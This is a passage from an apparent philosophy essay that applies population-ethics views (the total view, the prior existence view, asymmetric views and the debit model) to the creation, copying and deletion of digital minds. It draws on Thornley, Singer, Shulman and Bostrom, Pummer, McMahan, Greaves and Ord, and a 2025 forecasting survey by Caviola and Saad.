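| Lefty | does not exist | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Righty | does not exist | 100 | 10 | 60 |

If Lefty and Righty are both new beings, the prior existence view compares only Anna's 80 with her 70, so it implies that we should not choose Split A. But Anna seems better off in Split A. If only Lefty had survived the operation, we would say that Anna had gained many good years, and it is hard to see how she could lose them because Righty survived too.

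We might compromise by counting Lefty and Righty at half weight each. Split C then scores 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, less than the 80 for No Split. Yet Split B seems better for Anna than No Split, since Lefty's years alone would bring her to 100. Split C seems better for her than Split B, because Lefty and Righty together have 120 instead of 100 and share it equally. So Split C should be better for Anna than No Split, but the half weights rank it lower.

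The remaining option is to count both in full, as continuations of Anna. But if we then add up welfare in the usual way, we should be willing to split people with wonderful lives into a vast number of branches whose lives are each barely worth living. Thornley calls this Repugnant Fission. It closely resembles the Repugnant Conclusion, which people often adopt person-affecting views to avoid.

Thornley's cases concern human brains, but copying software could make such cases routine. Suppose a digital mind has 80 units of good life ahead of it, and a firm could divide its hardware among a thousand copies with 0.1 units each. If the copies count in full, the rule implies that the firm should do this, because the copies' lives total 100 units. The rule would also count the happiness of a million copies of an existing mind, but not that of a million equally happy minds designed from scratch.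 If the minds were miserable instead, the rule would give the firm a strong reason not to make the copies, but no reason not to make the new designs.

If a defender treats every copy as a new being, a mind would die whenever its owner changed data centres, because firms move software by copying it to another machine and erasing the original. The defender could instead say that a copy continues the original only if the original stops running, but then the mind's survival would depend on how promptly somebody erased the old file. Thornley objects to this sort of answer in Anna's case because how much Lefty's life matters to Anna should depend on her relation to Lefty, not on what happens to Righty.

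### Simple systems and digital persons

Under Singer's 1979 proposal, the total view would apply to simple sentient systems, which are not self-conscious, and the prior existence view would apply to digital persons, which are self-conscious. The sums for the firm's million minds are as follows.

| | Simple sentient systems | Digital persons |
|---|---|---|
| Create a million at +1 each | +1,001,000 | +1,000 |
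| Create a million at −1 each | −999,000 | +1,000 |

The proposal correctly implies that the firm should not create miserable simple systems. But because it protects persons only once they exist, it allows the firm to create a million miserable digital persons. This is an implausible result for a proposal designed to give persons more protection.

Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead to obsolete minds being erased often and newer ones being run on the same hardware. For simple systems, the proposal allows this as long as the new minds are at least as happy. Singer argued that such beings lose very little. If somebody killed merely conscious animals in their sleep and created similar ones to replace them, then from the perspective of the animals' own awareness, this would be no different from falling asleep and waking up. On this reasoning, a firm could delete a simple system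 every night and start another in the morning.

Under the rule, creating a replacement would not offset the loss of the good life a deleted digital person had left. Singer does not count newborn infants as persons, but Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds that would be psychologically mature from the start. These minds could have the potential for long lives but a very short life expectancy. Deleting one on its first day might deprive it of centuries of good life, and only a correspondingly large benefit to other existing beings would justify that.

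It would not always be obvious which group a system belonged to. Singer's test is whether a being has desires about its future that last through sleep or unconsciousness. A system might talk fluently about its plans without any desire that outlasted the conversation. Adding long-term memory might turn a simple system into a person. Under the 1979 proposal, a firm that wanted to stay free to delete and replace its minds would therefore have a reason to leave the memory out.

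## How the total view and other person-affecting views judge the same choice

Under the prior existence view, the firm's project scores +1,000 whether the million minds would be happy or miserable. Under each of its main rivals, the two versions get different scores.

| | Happy minds | Miserable minds |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | +1,001,000 | −999,000 |
| Person-affecting view with the procreation asymmetry | +1,000 | −999,000 |
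| Debit model, if unsatisfied desires come to 0.01 for each happy mind and 1 for each miserable mind | −9,000 | −999,000 |

All three views imply that the firm should not create the miserable minds, but they differ on the happy ones. On the total view, the firm should create them even if existing people lost 900,000 units instead of gaining 1,000. On the asymmetric view, the firm's only reason to create them is that existing people gain.

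Under the debit model, whether it is good to create the happy minds depends on how many of their desires go unsatisfied. If the remaining debit is more than 0.001 per mind, the million minds' total debit outweighs the benefit to existing people. But a designer could choose the desires. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody press a particular red button at least once. A mind with only the star preference would never have a debit. If a million minds each wanted only the button pressed, a single press would cancel all their debits.

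If satisfied preferences counted as credits, we would have a reason to fill every data centre with such minds. The debit model avoids that result, but it also ranks a mind that cares only about fourteen stars above one that loves its friends, writes music and leaves one symphony unfinished. This is the problem of the Peopled Universe again, but here a designer could act on the ranking. Some philosophers would exclude unreasonable preferences from a being's welfare, but that wouldn't change the ranking, because a mind whose only preference doesn't count still has a debit of zero.

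### Cheap lives and fast ones

Under the total view, more is at stake in creating digital minds than in creating humans, because digital minds might produce far more welfare from the same resources. A firm could copy a mature mind as soon as it had the hardware, so population growth that would take humans centuries might take years. Digital minds might also need much less energy. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

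Running a mind faster gives it more experience per calendar year. At first, doubling the speed would roughly double the hardware cost, so one mind at double speed would cost about as much as two minds at normal speed and have about as much experience. The total view treats these options as equally good if the experiences are equally happy. The prior existence view does not, because the faster mind may already exist, while the second mind's existence would depend on the choice.

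Digital pleasures might also be more intense than ours. Shulman and Bostrom suggest an evolutionary reason why our worst pains are stronger than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designer of digital minds would not have to copy this imbalance, and could also remove the boredom that dulls human enjoyment. But a designer could also create misery worse than any human has felt, so on the total view the possible losses grow with the possible gains.

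In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 to forecast whether and when digital minds will be created. The participants included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey counted only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were 90 per cent that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that someone will have done so was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

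Caviola and Saad then told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and asked how quickly digital minds' combined capacity for welfare would grow.

| Capacity for welfare equal to that of | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33.2 |
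| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 497.6 |

The means are much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries. Participants who expected fast growth often reasoned that anyone able to create one digital mind would already have the hardware to run many. Shiller is more cautious, and estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The two forecasts are hard to compare directly because Shiller counts systems with outward traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not they are sentient.

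Participants were much less sure whether the welfare would be good or bad. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, and a fifth of those who answered expected a negative balance. Optimists thought designers might aim for happiness, or that happy minds would work better. Pessimists worried about neglect, dull work and suffering during training.

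We should not rely heavily on these numbers. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The seven professional forecasters gave a median of only 15 per cent for digital minds by 2040, while the digital minds researchers and AI specialists gave about 50 per cent.

On the total view, the weak agreement about welfare matters more than the dates. If the million minds would be either all happy or all miserable, the firm should create them as long as the chance of happiness is above 49.95 per cent. The benefit to existing people hardly affects this threshold.

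### A billion barely happy minds

Suppose a data centre can run either a thousand minds whose lives are worth 1,000 each or a billion minds whose lives are worth 0.01 each. The totals are one million and ten million, so on the total view the operator should run the billion. This is a digital version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Nobody can create the enormous population that the human version requires, but a data centre operator might have to choose between two such ways of using the same chips.

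Whether the hardware would allow this choice depends on how welfare grows with the size of a mind. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if welfare grows more slowly than cost, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the greatest total welfare, while a few giant minds would do so if it grows faster. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

Either result threatens human claims on resources. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds qualify. As they multiply, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead spent the money where it did the most good, it might buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Digital minds could also outvote humans. These problems come from ordinary ideas about equality, and the prior existence view does not avoid them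 once the minds exist. But only the total view gives us a reason to create this situation for the sake of the new minds.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving digital minds everything. For humans, it might be over 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because an economy with digital minds could be much richer. The compromise would be hard to maintain because someone who strictly followed the total view would still have a reason to take the last 0.01 per cent.

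Some defenders of the total view accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reply that our intuition against it is untrustworthy. They can also point out that every alternative has drawbacks. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* (2017) that, for various lists of compelling principles, impossibility theorems show that no ranking of populations can satisfy every principle on the list. These theorems weaken the objection but don't answer it, because we still have to decide which principle to give up.

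Thornley (writing as EJT, 2024) presents a more direct argument by a colleague, Tomi Francis, in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*. In Francis's example, a hundred people already exist, and we could create ten billion more.

| | The hundred | The ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 each | do not exist |
| B | 41 each | 41 each |
| C | 40 each | 100 each |

B is better than A, because the hundred are better off and the extra people have good lives. C is better than B, because the hundred lose 1 each while ten billion people gain 59 each. So C must be better than A, and C differs from A only in having ten billion more happy people. On the prior existence view, applied to two outcomes at a time, both steps hold, but A and C are equally good.

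A defender could reply that B is better than A only when C is unavailable, because choosing B when we could choose C is unfair to the ten billion. Thornley finds this unconvincing, since everyone in B has an equally good life, and it would be odd to protect the ten billion from unfairness by not creating them. The argument is strong, but it shows only that adding very happy people can be good, not that enough barely happy lives could outweigh a smaller number of wonderful ones.

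### Zeke's complaint

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would bring a man, Zeke, into existence for 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Pressing it would neither help nor harm anyone else. On the prior existence view, it makes no difference whether we press it. This conclusion is harder to accept than Singer's verdict about the miserable child, because there are no parents or doctors whose feelings might explain why pressing the button seems wrong.

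Another button would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. Pummer explains the procreation asymmetry much as Narveson did: Zeke could complain about being created, but if Eve is never created, there is no one to complain. This explanation seems to give the right answer about the firm, which should not create a million Zekes for a benefit of 1,000 and need not create a million Eves.

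The asymmetry makes the firm's decision very sensitive to risk. If we weigh chances in the ordinary way, the firm should create its minds only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that they will be happy, compared with 49.95 per cent on the total view. Now suppose 990,000 of the minds would be happy and 10,000 miserable. If happy minds cannot offset miserable ones, the score is 1,000 minus 10,000, and the firm should not go ahead. On some asymmetric views, happy lives can offset miserable ones but never add to the score, which would then be +1,000. The stricter version is hard to apply to humans, because any large group of children will probably include some whose lives go terribly.

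McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, raised a deeper problem for the asymmetry, which arises within a single life. Suppose a mind would have 100 units of good experience and 5 of bad. If the good experience counted for nothing, the 5 units would be a reason not to create the mind, and creating almost anyone would be wrong unless others benefited. To avoid this, defenders of the asymmetry must let the good cancel the bad, but they must also deny that the remaining 95 units are a reason to create the mind. For people who already exist, good experiences both cancel bad ones and give us reasons to act. McMahan could find no explanation of why good experiences should only cancel bad ones when we create someone, and called the assumption ad hoc.

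Pummer offers an explanation by distinguishing reasons that require an act from reasons that merely permit it. If you could save a stranger from a boulder only by losing your legs, the loss would permit you to refuse but not require you to. Similarly, a new being's happiness might permit us to create it despite some suffering, without requiring us to. This makes McMahan's distinction less mysterious, because we already accept something like it elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the loss that permits you to refuse is your own, while the happiness that might permit us to create a new mind would be that mind's and not ours.

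Pummer's view can also require us to create beings who would suffer less in place of different beings who would suffer more, so it handles many non-identity cases. It seems to do less well when the beings would differ only in happiness. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, describes a couple whose child will have almost no sense of smell unless the woman takes a medicine for six weeks before conceiving. Waiting would mean having a different child who would enjoy food more. Most of us think they should wait, but if happiness never requires us to create anyone, it is hard to see why. McMahan concludes that we have a reason to create happy beings, although it is weaker than our reason not to create miserable ones.

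### Amy, Bobby and the two levers

Thornley uses such cases to pose a dilemma for every view that permits us to create happy people but doesn't require it. Suppose we can create either Amy, whose life would be worth 1, or Bobby, whose life would be worth 100. Narrow person-affecting views permit either choice, while wide ones require us to create Bobby.

Suppose we can also create both, with lives worth 10 each. If a narrow view still permits creating Amy alone, it permits an option that is worse for Amy than creating both and leaves out another good life. If it permits creating both, it lets us reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add a mediocre life. If it permits only creating Bobby alone, then creating Amy alone has become wrong only because we gained another wrong option. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of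 blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he learned there was also cherry.

Wide views avoid this problem but have trouble when we make choices one at a time. Suppose that pulling a left lever creates Amy, and pulling a right lever prevents Bobby's creation. If the levers are tied together, we must choose between Amy and Bobby, and pulling both levers is wrong on a wide view. If the levers are separate, a wide view may permit each pull, although the result is the same. It could instead forbid pulling both in sequence, but then whether a couple may decline to have a child might depend on a child they had many years ago.

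Perhaps the best reply is to compare populations of equal size first, as the economist Partha Dasgupta proposed, and rule out any option that is worse than another with the same number of people. We then choose the remaining option that is best for independent beings. This rules out creating Amy alone, since we could create Bobby instead. A defender can add that we should judge a series of choices as a single plan when we know about them in advance. That seems strained for a couple planning a family over decades, but natural for a firm that creates thousands of minds under one policy.

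The proposal still permits creating both Amy and Bobby at 10 each, and it has a worse problem with digital minds. Suppose a firm can create either a million minds at 60 each or a million and one different minds at 20 each. Because the populations differ in size, the first step rules out neither, and the second step ignores all the new minds. If existing people gained anything from the extra mind, the proposal implies that the firm should create the less happy population. Digital populations will seldom be exactly equal in size, because a firm can add one more mind at very little cost.

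### Ten per cent of a very large number

Every view has serious problems, so we might give some weight to several. De Lazari-Radek and Singer used their 10 per cent weight to argue for reducing the risk of human extinction. So many people might live in the future that counting even a tenth of their welfare would usually justify the effort.

The same is true of the firm's million minds. At 10 per cent, the happy version scores +101,000 and the miserable version −99,000, so both verdicts match those of the total view. The minds' misery would outweigh the benefit to existing people at any weight above 0.1 per cent. With a billion minds, a weight of 0.1 per cent would make their misery count a thousand times as much as the benefit. A small weight therefore corrects the prior existence view's worst mistake, but it also brings back most of the total view's demands.

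Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, examine a method for handling this uncertainty in which we multiply the value each view gives an option by our confidence in that view, then add the results. They show that as populations grow, the total view eventually outweighs many of its rivals, including the prior existence view, however little confidence we have in the total view. In one example, settling 100,000 planets would lower everyone's quality of life on Earth by 10 per cent for a century. Under this method, with fairly cautious assumptions about the colonies, we should settle the planets if our confidence in the total view is more than about one in 100 million.

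An obvious objection to this method is that the view that gives the most weight to numbers will determine every choice about large populations, even if it is almost certainly false. The method also leads to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, whichever view we think most likely. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who reject the method for this reason. They also note that the result depends on how we compare value between theories. Their figures assume that a unit of welfare for an existing person matters equally on both views. If we instead scale the theories to have equal influence, the total view may not prevail in realistic cases.

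However, increasing the number of minds does not make the total view outweigh every rival. Suppose 1 per cent of new minds would be miserable at −1 and the rest happy at +1. Each additional hundred minds then adds 98 units on the total view and subtracts 1 on a strict asymmetric view. Both totals grow in proportion to the population. So if we divide our confidence between these two views, we should create the minds only if we have more than about 1 per cent confidence in the total view, whether there would be a million minds or a trillion.

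A critical-level view, on which a life is an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive threshold, could reverse the verdict. If we had 40 per cent confidence in the total view and 10 per cent in a view with a critical level of 10, the two together would work like a single view with a critical level of 2. The firm's happy minds, at +1 each, would then count against the project, and adding more of them would strengthen the case against it.

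### A moratorium until 2040

Caviola and Saad also asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, setting aside whether anyone could enforce it. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median answer was 5 and the most common was 6. Only 8 of the 65 people who answered thought it would be bad, although many were unsure.

One popular argument for a pause was that it would give us time to learn how to design happier minds. On the prior existence view, this gives us no reason to pause for the minds' sake, because the minds created after 2040 would not be the ones that would have been created before then. The view would count the pause's effects on existing people, who would have to do without some products but might gain some protection from unsafe AI or from competition for energy and computing power.

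The case for a moratorium is much stronger on an asymmetric view, because preventing a miserable mind is a gain and preventing a happy one is no loss. The debit model supports a moratorium for a similar reason, unless the minds would have almost no unsatisfied desires. Some participants feared that hardware would pile up during the moratorium, so that huge numbers of digital minds would suddenly arrive once it ended. If that meant more suffering overall, these views would count against the moratorium too.

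On the total view, the case for a pause depends heavily on whether it would end. Suppose digital minds would otherwise live well for a thousand years, with the same total welfare each year. A fifteen-year delay would lose 1.5 per cent of that welfare, so it would be worthwhile if it made the remaining years 2 per cent better. But even with that improvement, a 1 per cent chance of the ban becoming permanent would make the delay a mistake. Some of the survey's participants gave this risk as a reason against a moratorium, since a permanent ban could prevent a great moral good. On the asymmetric view, a permanent ban would not harm the minds that were never created.
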